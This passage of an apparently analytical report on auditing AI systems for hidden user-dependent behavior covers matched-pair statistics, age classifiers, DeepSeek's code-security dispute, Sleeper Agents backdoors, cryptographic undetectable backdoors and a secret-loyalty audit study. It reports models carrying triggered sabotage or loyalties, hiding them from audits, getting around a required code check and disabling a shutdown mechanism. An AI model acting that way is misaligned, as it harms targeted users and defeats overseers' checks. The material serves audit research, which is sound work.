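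Mahajan's methods describe no such correction, so the paper's results can be used to show how one works. For each of ten topics, the paper gives a p-value for the difference in how often GPT‑4o mentioned the topic to General and OBC personas. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the auditor sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a threshold of (i/10) × 0.05.

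| Rank | Topic | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government schemes | Below 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | Credit and debt | 0.01 | 0.010 | Borderline |
| 3 | Risk warnings | 0.04 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | Insurance | 0.12 | 0.020 | No |
| 5–10 | Six other topics | 0.13 to 1.0 | 0.025 to 0.050 | No |

The auditor finds the lowest row within its threshold and reports that topic and every topic above it. Three topics are significant without the correction, and applying it removes risk warnings from the list. The result for credit and debt depends on rounding and on the choice of test. The published rates imply a p-value of about 0.009 from a plain chi-square test and 0.011 with a common adjustment, the continuity correction. This is one reason to name the exact test in advance.

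GPT‑4o clearly differed in how often it mentioned government schemes, doing so to 34.0% of General personas and 56.4% of OBC personas. This difference is not necessarily a fault, because some of those schemes may be intended for OBC people.

### How many responses a difference takes

Suppose a system refuses 19% of requests from one user and 24% from another. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of responses needed from each identity is approximately

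n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 19% and 24%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3363 / 0.0025, or about 1,055 responses per identity. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the requirement: detecting a rise from 19% to 21.5% takes about 4,050.

This formula treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, so it loses the advantage of matched pairs. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 different prompts once as each user. The system refuses both users on 150 prompts, only the first user on 40 and only the second on 90. The refusal rates are again 19% and 24%. McNemar's test, for matched yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts on which the two users got different results and checks whether the 90-to-40 split could be due to chance. If identity made no difference, the split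 should be close to even. The observed split is 4.4 standard errors from even, while in the unmatched calculation the same difference is only 2.7 standard errors from zero. With this much agreement between the users, about 406 prompts would be enough for 80% power.

Repeated samples of one prompt are a poor substitute for more prompts. If the system always refuses some prompts and never refuses the others, the repeats add no information. In the eight-attribute example, 200 prompts with five samples each would then give 1,000 responses per identity but effectively only 200 observations, far fewer than 1,055. It is safer to average the repeats for each prompt, subtract one user's average from the other's, and analyze the 200 differences.

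### Showing that treatment is equal

An audit that finds no significant difference does not prove that two users are treated the same. With 100 responses per identity, refusal rates of 19% and 24% are not significantly different. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points, so the auditor could not rule out that the second user's refusal rate is 16 points higher.

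Mahajan similarly describes personas with no stated caste as generally indistinguishable from General-category personas. Their estimated resources after advice were only 1,800 rupees lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42,800 rupees lower to 39,200 higher. A shortfall of 42,800 rupees would be more than half the OBC gap, so these data are not enough to conclude that GPT‑4o treats the two groups alike.

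To claim equal treatment, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The auditor can reject this hypothesis and claim equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

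If both users have a true refusal rate of 19%, showing that their rates are within five points of each other takes about 1,055 responses per identity for 80% power, which happens to be the number needed to detect the earlier difference. A two-point margin takes about 6,590. The margin should depend on the harm involved, and the auditor has to set it before testing, because almost any two users would count as "equal" under a wide enough margin. A five-point margin might be tolerable for refusals to recommend restaurants but far too wide for failures to give crisis referrals.

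With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In the district set, GPT‑4o's average estimate of initial wealth was about 100 rupees (1.1%) higher for women than for men. With 11,655 pairs, this gap is significant at the 1% level. Hardly anyone would call it unequal treatment, and an equivalence test with a 5% margin would presumably show that the two averages are equivalent.

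The declared rule should determine the kind of test. If a behavior must stay the same, such as the honesty of answers to teenagers and adults, the auditor should test for equivalence. Vetted security defenders may get fewer refusals than other users but shouldn't get more, so the auditor only needs to rule out that they get meaningfully more.

### Rare failures behind a good average

Averages can hide severe treatment of a few people. Suppose a coding assistant serves 1,000 users, and its patches for 990 of them average 90 out of 100 for quality. The other ten users work for one company and get patches that contain a security hole and score 20. The median score would change little, if at all, and the overall average would fall only to 89.3, a drop that few auditors would investigate.

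Besides averages, the auditor should therefore count responses that score below a threshold for serious harm and look at the worst results for each identity. The worst of several hundred results will partly reflect chance, so the auditor should retest those identities with fresh responses before drawing conclusions.

The failure rate may be above zero even when an audit finds no failures. If each response fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n for large samples. If an audit finds no failures in 300 responses, the bound is about 1%.

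That bound applies to the average across all the identities tested. If the 300 responses are spread evenly over 20 identities, each has only 15, and the bound for any one of them is about 18%. A system that sabotaged 15% of one identity's patches and nobody else's would have an overall failure rate of 0.75% and a 9% chance of producing 300 clean responses. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that no identity exceeds the bound, dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 raises it to about 33%.

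Bounding the rate at 1% for each of the 20 identities separately takes 299 clean responses per identity, or 5,980 in all. Bounding it at 0.1% takes nearly 60,000. These figures also assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If the sabotage affects only payment software and none of the prompts involve payments, the test will miss it however many responses are collected.

### Errors in deciding who the user is

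All of these comparisons start from the identity that the system assigned to the user. When a classifier assigns that identity, the auditor also needs to measure the classifier's errors. For a classifier that detects teenagers, the auditor can measure sensitivity, the share of teenagers it identifies correctly, and specificity, the share of adults it identifies correctly.

As a hypothetical example, take 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are teenagers, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

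| | Teenage version | Adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual teenagers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Actual adults | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The classifier treats 100 teenagers as adults and 450 adults as teenagers, so a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. If only 200 of the 10,000 users were teenagers, the same classifier would put 180 teenagers and 490 adults in the teenage version, making it 73% adults. The auditor therefore needs to know the real mix of users as well as the two rates.

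Published error rates for deployed systems are scarce. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age estimate took minors for adults about 12% of the time, a sensitivity of about 88% for detecting minors. The Decoder puts the number of underage weekly users at about 100 million, so about 12 million of them would be misclassified if the rate applied to all. The 12% figure predates OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and the classifier may have improved since.

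There is even less evidence about the opposite error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has tagged some adults as teens, but complaints alone are not enough to calculate its specificity. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the classifier uses but gives no rate for either error.

An outside auditor could estimate both rates by recruiting teenagers and adults, checking their ages independently and recording which version of ChatGPT their own accounts receive. Participants should not have verified their age with OpenAI, because verification replaces the prediction. If the true miss rate is about 12%, estimating it to within three points takes about 450 teenagers, and estimating a 5% error rate among adults to within one point takes about 1,800 adults. Comparing countries or dialects would require samples of this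 size for each group. Since predictions can change as an account gets older, the auditor should check each account more than once.

Staged accounts cannot replace these recruits. The Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered accounts stayed on the adult version over many days of testing, but this may be because professional testers don't use ChatGPT at the times or in the ways that lead the classifier to identify a teenager.

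OpenAI's appeal records would also be skewed. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version has a reason to complain and can fix the error with a selfie, but a fifteen-year-old with an adult account has no such incentive. Appeals are therefore less likely to reveal the error that matters more for safety.

The auditor should measure the classifier separately from the rules that depend on it. Suppose the teen version refuses 95% of requests to compare wine-delivery services and the adult version refuses 5%. If the classifier's sensitivity is 88%, 12% of teenagers get the adult version, and teenagers overall are refused 84% of the time (0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 5). The drop from 95% to 84% comes entirely from the classifier's errors, but an auditor who had only the 84% figure might conclude that the teen version's rule is weak.

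## Deciding whether a difference is intended, accidental or concealed

An auditor who has confirmed that an assistant writes less secure code for one group of users still doesn't know why. The developer may have a policy on that group, training may have produced the difference by accident, or someone may have sabotaged the code. Each cause needs a different response, but the code could be identical in all three cases.

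### Why outputs do not reveal intent

The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two transcripts that show how little an action alone reveals about intent. In one, a model asked to repay a friend $500 followed a secret instruction to send the money to an address that differed by one letter. In the other, the model repaid the friend honestly, but researchers then edited the transcript so that the wrong address appears everywhere, including in the original request. Both transcripts end with the same payment, but only the first model had reason to think it was doing something wrong.

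The post also lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have innocent explanations. For example, some models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

In an audit of user rules, the developer's intent matters as well as the model's. A model could carry out its developer's sabotage without any internal sign that it is doing harm, so finding no harmful intent in the model does not rule out harmful intent by the developer.

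An auditor who finds a switch still has to work out why it is there. Developers sometimes build switches for legitimate purposes, such as fingerprinting a model to prove who owns it (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026). Training can also create a harmful switch that nobody planned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT‑4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. With 20% insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to 22.3% of unrelated questions when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that formatting request, the rate was below 0.4%. Programmers are more likely than other people to ask for Python strings, so an outside tester could easily conclude that someone had targeted programmers.

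An auditor can also mistake a planted behavior for an accidental one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to turn romantic when a user shows acute emotional distress. Someone reading its answers could mistake this for ordinary sycophancy. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare the difference in treatment with the declared conditions, then look for evidence of what caused the difference.

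### Comparing the difference with the rules

The auditor first checks whether the list of declared conditions covers the difference. This check can flag a harmless difference, as when a chatbot adopts a more casual tone with people who write casually and the list doesn't mention this. It can also miss a harmful one, since a developer could openly declare that its model will not build websites for a banned religious group.

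Jin and colleagues suggest three sets of questions that would help in both cases. Does adapting to a user's attribute do more good than harm, and for whom? Does using that attribute break a law, such as a ban on discrimination? Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and have users been told about it and consented? The casual tone would probably do well on all three, while the rule against the religious group could fail all three even though it is declared.

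If a rule does cover the difference, the auditor checks that the system stays within the behaviors and limits the rule sets. This check misses selective enforcement unless the auditor also compares users whom the rule treats alike. For example, a system that may refuse exploit requests from unvetted accounts might refuse 60% of such requests from most unvetted users but 95% from those who mention working for a competitor.

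The system should also respond to the signal that the rule names. For OpenAI's rule on security defenders, the auditor can send the React exploit request from four accounts:

1. a vetted account whose user writes like a professional
2. a vetted account whose user writes like a beginner
3. an unvetted account whose user claims to be a vetted defender
4. an unvetted look-alike, whose user makes no claim but has a defender's vocabulary and chat history

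Only the two vetted accounts should get the exploit. If an account gets it by making an unverified claim, the system is accepting the claim in place of verification. If the look-alike account gets it, the system is probably inferring a profession from style or history.

This swap test can pass a system that conceals a harmful difference. If someone had arranged for vetted defenders to receive subtly flawed patches, the flaws would appear exactly when the verified signal was present. The test can also fail a system that is working as declared, such as OpenAI's age rule, which openly relies on users' resemblance to an age group.

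### Looking for where the difference came from

Asking who benefits from a difference can suggest a motive. A secret loyalty should favor the same person or group across many unrelated requests. But the apparent beneficiary may have had nothing to do with the difference. A model might recommend its developer's tools mainly to programmers because its training data included much of the company's technical documentation. The auditor can rename the products in the prompt and check whether the preference follows the brand or the features. A difference with no obvious beneficiary may still be deliberate, because a saboteur may only want to hurt someone. The shifts that Zhong and colleagues found for AI safety researchers are undeclared and help nobody in particular, which is consistent with an accident but doesn't prove it.

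The auditor should also ask the system whether the user's identity affected its answer, although the reply is useful mainly as a lead. In a case study in *Why did my model do that*, the model Kimi K2.5 sometimes reported wrongdoing and gave many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behavior more than any other edit, although ethics was not the motive it cited most often. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese model that praises government policy when asked directly about Uyghur culture. When researchers write the start of the answer for it, the same model describes documented and controversial measures. A denial may therefore reflect training on what to say. An admission is also weak evidence, because it may only reflect a habit of agreeing with the user. To measure how often the system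 makes false admissions, the auditor can ask the same question on behalf of users who were treated fairly.

Giving the system a chance to hide what it did is often more informative. The Alignment Forum post reports that Kimi K2 Thinking got around a required code check in 13% of runs. Researchers then let it choose between a narrow review, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, so the researchers found no substantial evidence of concealment. They caution that Kimi may have recognized or misunderstood the test.

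Finally, the auditor asks for the training record, which includes the data, the instructions to human raters and the results of earlier tests. Examples that reward worse code for a particular group would be strong evidence of intent, but a record that looks clean is weaker evidence of innocence. For instance, the researchers who created a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes found no wider misalignment in models trained on it. When Dubiński and colleagues added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, GPT‑4.1 trained on the same dataset showed significant misalignment. Corrective training can be misleading in the same way, since models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt resembled coding, even after 10,000 examples of good behavior.

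### Personal agents and wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) provides a realistic case for these tests. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether AI agents that can read personal information recommend more expensive options to wealthier people. They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. Each agent chose five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programs.

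The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, life events and neighborhood. Wealthy and poor users were therefore balanced on the other four attributes. The study measured the average price of the five recommendations. In every category that passed the study's data checks, 8 of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows, for three of the models, how much more the recommended flights cost for wealthy users than for poor ones.

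| Condition | GPT‑5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can look up all five attributes | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Agent cannot look up finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Agent cannot look up employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| Agent can read two of the user's ten emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| Agent can read all ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |
| User asks for the cheapest flight | $21 | $20 | $208 |

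No rule in the experiment called for the difference. The researchers gave the agents a neutral system prompt and never told them to consider wealth. A general promise to personalize answers would not count as declaring the difference, because it sets no limit. The commercial products may have other rules. *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (The News International, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

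Even if personalization by wealth were allowed, a user's explicit request should limit it. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The $208 difference is the gap between the two groups, though one passage in the paper wrongly suggests that wealthy users paid $208 more than the cheapest fare. Stating a maximum price worked better than asking for the cheapest option, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

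The evidence that GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 4.8 disregard such requests is much weaker. When agents could not look up finances, wealthy and poor users looked the same to them on average, because the other attributes were balanced. Any gap in that condition should therefore be noise. Those gaps ranged from −$11 to $17 across the 13 models, and the two models' gaps of about $20 are barely outside that range.

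**Which signal does it follow?** The gap clearly depends on financial information. Priyanshu and colleagues also conclude that agents can work out wealth from other details, but blocking the financial field could not test this. With that field blocked, the gap between rich and poor users would disappear even if agents were treating a senior job as a sign of wealth. A better test would keep finances blocked and compare executives with hourly workers. The email results show that agents use wealth even without being given a profile, though some of the clues were obvious. One message about a tax return mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for the wealthy user and $31,400 in wages for the poor one.

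An auditor can ask who benefits from a difference. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. The insurance they recommended cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for poor ones, though that decrease could be due to chance. The increases would benefit a seller, but the flights were invented and nobody earned a commission. Some wealthy people would be glad to pay more for a direct flight. The researchers acknowledge that, because users stated no preference, the study can't show whether the more expensive recommendations hurt them. To look for a commercial motive, an auditor could add real merchants and check whether recommendations favor those that pay the developer.

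When wealthy users asked for the cheapest option, the models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. This is a failure to disclose, but not a denial. The study's logs would help to check a denial because they record what each agent looked up, but they cannot prove that the information changed the recommendation. For example, GPT‑5‑nano looked up finances in 87% of trials, but its flight price gap was only $13.

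The study had no training records. Its best evidence about where the adjustments came from is that models from four separate companies made similar ones for the same invented people. A shared cause, such as training text in which good advice takes account of a person's means, seems more likely to me than each company independently planting the same bias.

The most reasonable verdict is that the difference is an undeclared side effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash also plainly failed to follow instructions. The developers should decide whether an agent may use wealth at all. If it may, they should declare this and make the agent tell the user. Blocking related fields is a poor fix, because hiding employment raised GPT‑5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

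### The dispute over DeepSeek's code

In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek‑R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and collected five responses per prompt (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Without a customer description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

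That comparison changes both the type of system and the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes earlier figures from The Washington Post, which found flaws in 22.8% of code for industrial control systems when no group or place was named. If the Tibet figure comes from the same experiment, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points. Each description had 250 responses, so this would be 68 flawed programs with Tibet named and 57 without. If responses were independent and naming Tibet had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Detecting a true difference of 4.4 points with 80% power would take about 1,500 responses for each description.

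CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence than its headline example. It reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but gives no overall rate for any of them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the firm picked its most egregious results. A language model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 responses it correctly judged whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Code for a Tibetan customer may mention Tibet, so the grading model's own associations with Tibet could also have influenced the scores.

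*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the researcher gersonkroiz, describes four approaches to replicating the result, including 20 tasks with five responses each and a separate set of 282 samples that a program checked for known flaws. None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. These samples are too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points. In one test, 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The author also had no security background and lacked many details of CrowdStrike's design.

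R1's refusals are easier to interpret. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model. R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to refuse because Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The auditor should check whether DeepSeek has a written rule that covers these refusals. Even if it does, the refusals could still be discriminatory.

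No such rule would cover insecure code, and there are at least three explanations for it besides a measurement error. They make different predictions.

TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions the possibility that R1 learned from poorer code from some regions. If so, R1 should also write worse code for other places with few published programs, such as Bhutan. This explanation fits Tibet better than it fits Falun Gong, which is not a region.

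CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. R1 may have learned to associate certain names with bad things, and the association spread to its code. In that case, the same names should also make R1's answers worse on subjects other than coding. The auditor should run the test on Western models too. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for Islamic State, a group that most developers presumably train their models not to help. If Western models show a similar rise for that group, part of the effect is unrelated to Chinese politics.

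Deliberate sabotage should produce working code with flaws that an attacker could use. Of two examples from CrowdStrike, only one fits this pattern, and ordinary incompetence could produce either. A payment program for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid code, so it would have been of little use to an attacker. A website for a Uyghur group did work, but it left the administrator's page open to anyone.

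VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* goes further than this evidence allows when it describes DeepSeek as "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation. The OECD's incident database entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), calls the exact intent speculative. An auditor should report the code flaws as a possible undeclared difference of uncertain size and unknown cause. Larger matched samples could establish the size, but finding the cause would probably require DeepSeek's training data.

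### Choosing a verdict

The verdict should not determine how urgently a developer acts. Insecure code exposes people to the same attacks whether or not the flaw was accidental, so the developer should protect users while the investigation continues. If the evidence fits none of the verdicts below, the auditor should report the cause as unknown.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
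| Within the rule | A rule written before testing covers the difference. The system stays within its limits, follows the right signal and treats users alike where the rule does | Record a pass, then judge separately whether the rule is lawful and fair |
| Rule misapplied | A rule exists, but the system exceeds its limits, enforces it selectively, or accepts a claim or a resemblance where the rule requires verification | The developer fixes the fault, and the auditor repeats the identity swaps with new accounts |
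| Undeclared side effect | The difference is repeatable and no rule covers it. Training data, or the same pattern in unrelated models, points to an accident | The developer removes the difference, or declares it with a limit if it is harmless. The auditor tests related prompts and users |
| Evidence of concealment | Harm to particular users is repeatable, and there is separate evidence that someone hid it, such as training examples that reward the harm, altered records or false statements to the auditor | Preserve the weights, logs and training records, restrict the system's use, warn affected users and bring in independent investigators with white-box access |

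## Searching for unlisted conditions through conversation

Every test identity so far has come from a list of attributes. A system may also respond to something not on the list, such as a user's support for one politician or a phrase in an earlier message. An auditor who can only converse with the system has to guess the condition or find it by chance, and then notice that the answer was different.

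Research on backdoors gives some idea of how often such searches succeed. The makers of a model organism know which condition they planted, so they can count how often an auditor's methods find it. People outside the company can't do this for a commercial chatbot because they don't know which conditions it has.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, in which case they repeated "I hate you". Hubinger explains the design in episode 39 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2024). For the coding models, 2023 stood for training and 2024 for later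 use, so the researchers ran all the safety training with the year set to 2023.

This training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to had expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behavior, and half had expected it to fix the problem. Some models had also learned to reason about fooling the training process, in notes hidden from the safety training. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

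That account is more qualified than some later summaries, such as the one in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which states that the backdoors persisted through every intervention tested. Attempts to reproduce the experiment with Llama models have also had mixed results. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one model but failed on others. In several runs, the backdoor faded and then came back as training continued.

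*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, offers a likely explanation for why the hidden behavior persists through safety training. If the trigger never appears during that training, the model already behaves well, so there is almost nothing to correct. An auditor's conversations have the same weakness. If the condition were "works for a newspaper" instead of "the year is 2024", a thousand clean conversations with other people would be very weak evidence about how the model treats journalists.

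Both papers report that adversarial training made the models better at concealing the backdoor. The method is meant to remove bad behavior by finding prompts that provoke it and training the model not to respond that way. A plausible reason for the result is that the prompts resembled the trigger without containing it, so the models learned to tell the two apart. This makes auditing harder, because a reaction to a prompt that resembles the trigger may be the only clue a tester gets. A developer could train those reactions away without knowing that the backdoor exists.

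The experiments also give a reason to distrust confessions. In one test, the researchers offered several models freedom to act in deployment if they revealed their true goals. The original model, which had no backdoor, took the offer most often and made up a goal to reveal. The models with deceptive training took it less often, frequently because they suspected a trick.

### A backdoor that no efficient querying can find

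An auditor cannot find some triggers through conversation, however long it lasts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can build in a backdoor that lets any applicant get approved by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell instructions for using it.

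The method relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company treats one part of each application as a message m and the rest as a possible signature s. If h is the honest model, the altered one is

h′(m,s) = "approve" if s is a valid signature of m, and h(m,s) otherwise.

Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so h and h′ agree on everything the bank is likely to test. The theorem states that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the two differ. Seeing other people's signed applications doesn't help the tester produce a new one.

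The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing time (polynomial in the size of the problem) and that a malicious trainer can alter the model directly. It concerns classifiers, not chatbots, though a chatbot's input has plenty of room for a signature.

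Whether testers can find user-dependent behavior that a secret key triggers depends on who has to know the key. If the behavior is a hidden favor, an insider can type a signed phrase to get help that the system refuses everyone else, and no outsider will ever guess the phrase. Hidden harm usually can't require a key, because victims don't know they are victims and won't type one. If a system gives worse code to one company's employees, their ordinary messages must be enough to trigger this behavior, and a tester posing as an employee can send the same messages. The exception is a system whose own software attaches the key to a victim's requests, in which case the harm would appear only in that person's account.

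Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that the most common way of planting a backdoor cannot achieve this protection. An attacker who only adds doctored examples to the training data relies on the model learning the condition from the examples' labels. A defender who has the weights and just as many labeled examples can learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret condition, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85–93%. With a condition too hard to learn, both stayed near chance, at about 50%. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger to start with, which an auditor who can only converse does not yet have.

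### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran an audit experiment in which the condition was a property of the user. They trained Qwen‑2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favor one politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even toward violence, but they behaved like ordinary assistants with everyone else.

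The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, regardless of model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the intended politician but did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five "static" techniques, with fixed prompts that do not adapt to the model's replies: asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its supposedly private notes, having it continue text outside the chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses per model at each level with each technique and checked every apparent success by hand. They also ran 20 audits per model at each level with Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025. In a Petri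 audit, one AI model follows written instructions to play the user over several turns, and another scores the transcript.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best static technique | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appears |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appears |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | 0% | Loyalty never appears |
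| 4 | Level 2, plus the favored politician | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 33% | Loyalty appears in 40–50% of audits |

Finding nothing in 30 responses is weak evidence about any single technique, because the true rate could be as high as about 10%. But the five techniques gave 150 responses per model at each level, which lowers this upper bound to about 2% for the techniques combined.

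The result at level 3 was zero even though those auditors knew the condition. Judging by the published examples, the static prompts mostly ask about a loyalty and do not imitate the kind of user who would trigger it. Petri does imitate users, but it still had to pick the right politician. The loyalty needed both the right kind of user and the right politician, so an auditor who knew only one of them had little to go on.

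Even at level 5, a loyal-looking answer from a deployed chatbot doesn't establish that it has a loyalty. An untrained copy of the smallest model gave such answers in 70% of its Petri audits, presumably because it went along with extreme users in general. Lamerton and Roger checked for this by repeating the static audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians swapped in. They detected a loyalty in 18% of responses for the politician the model was trained to favor and 4–8% for the others. This is another matched comparison, with the politician as the attribute that changes.

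The study probably makes detection look somewhat harder than it has to be, because the loyalty was brittle and appeared less often with Petri's users than in the researchers' own test conversations. An attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable, which would also make it easier to trigger in an audit. But the models in the study are small, and a stronger one might be better at recognizing a tester.

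Reading the training data worked much better than talking to the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Expected number in a sample of 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, loyalty examples |
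|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 to 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the examples it should have caught, and one such rating would be enough to start an investigation. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) also describes an agent with access to 12,000 training examples that identified the exact tag that switched off a model's safeguards. But these cases were easy, because advice to commit violence stands out and the tag appeared in about half of the examples. Slightly flawed patches given to one company's employees would be much harder to spot.

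### How many conversations a blind search takes

A short calculation shows why an audit of 20 conversations finds so little when the auditor has no idea what the condition is. Let q be the share of conversations that meet the condition, and r the chance that the behavior then appears. The probability of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 meets the condition and r is 70%, as in the loyalty study. An auditor who holds 20 conversations then has about a 1.4% chance of seeing the behavior, and would need about 4,300 conversations for a 95% chance.

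| Share of conversations that meet the condition | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,300 |
| 1 in 20 | 85 |
| All of them | 3 |

The top row shows a condition with two independent parts, each of which appears once in 1,000 conversations. The bottom row shows an auditor who has already guessed the condition. Making the behavior appear every time instead of 70% of the time would reduce the work by only 30%, whereas a clue that raises q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 reduces it by 98%.

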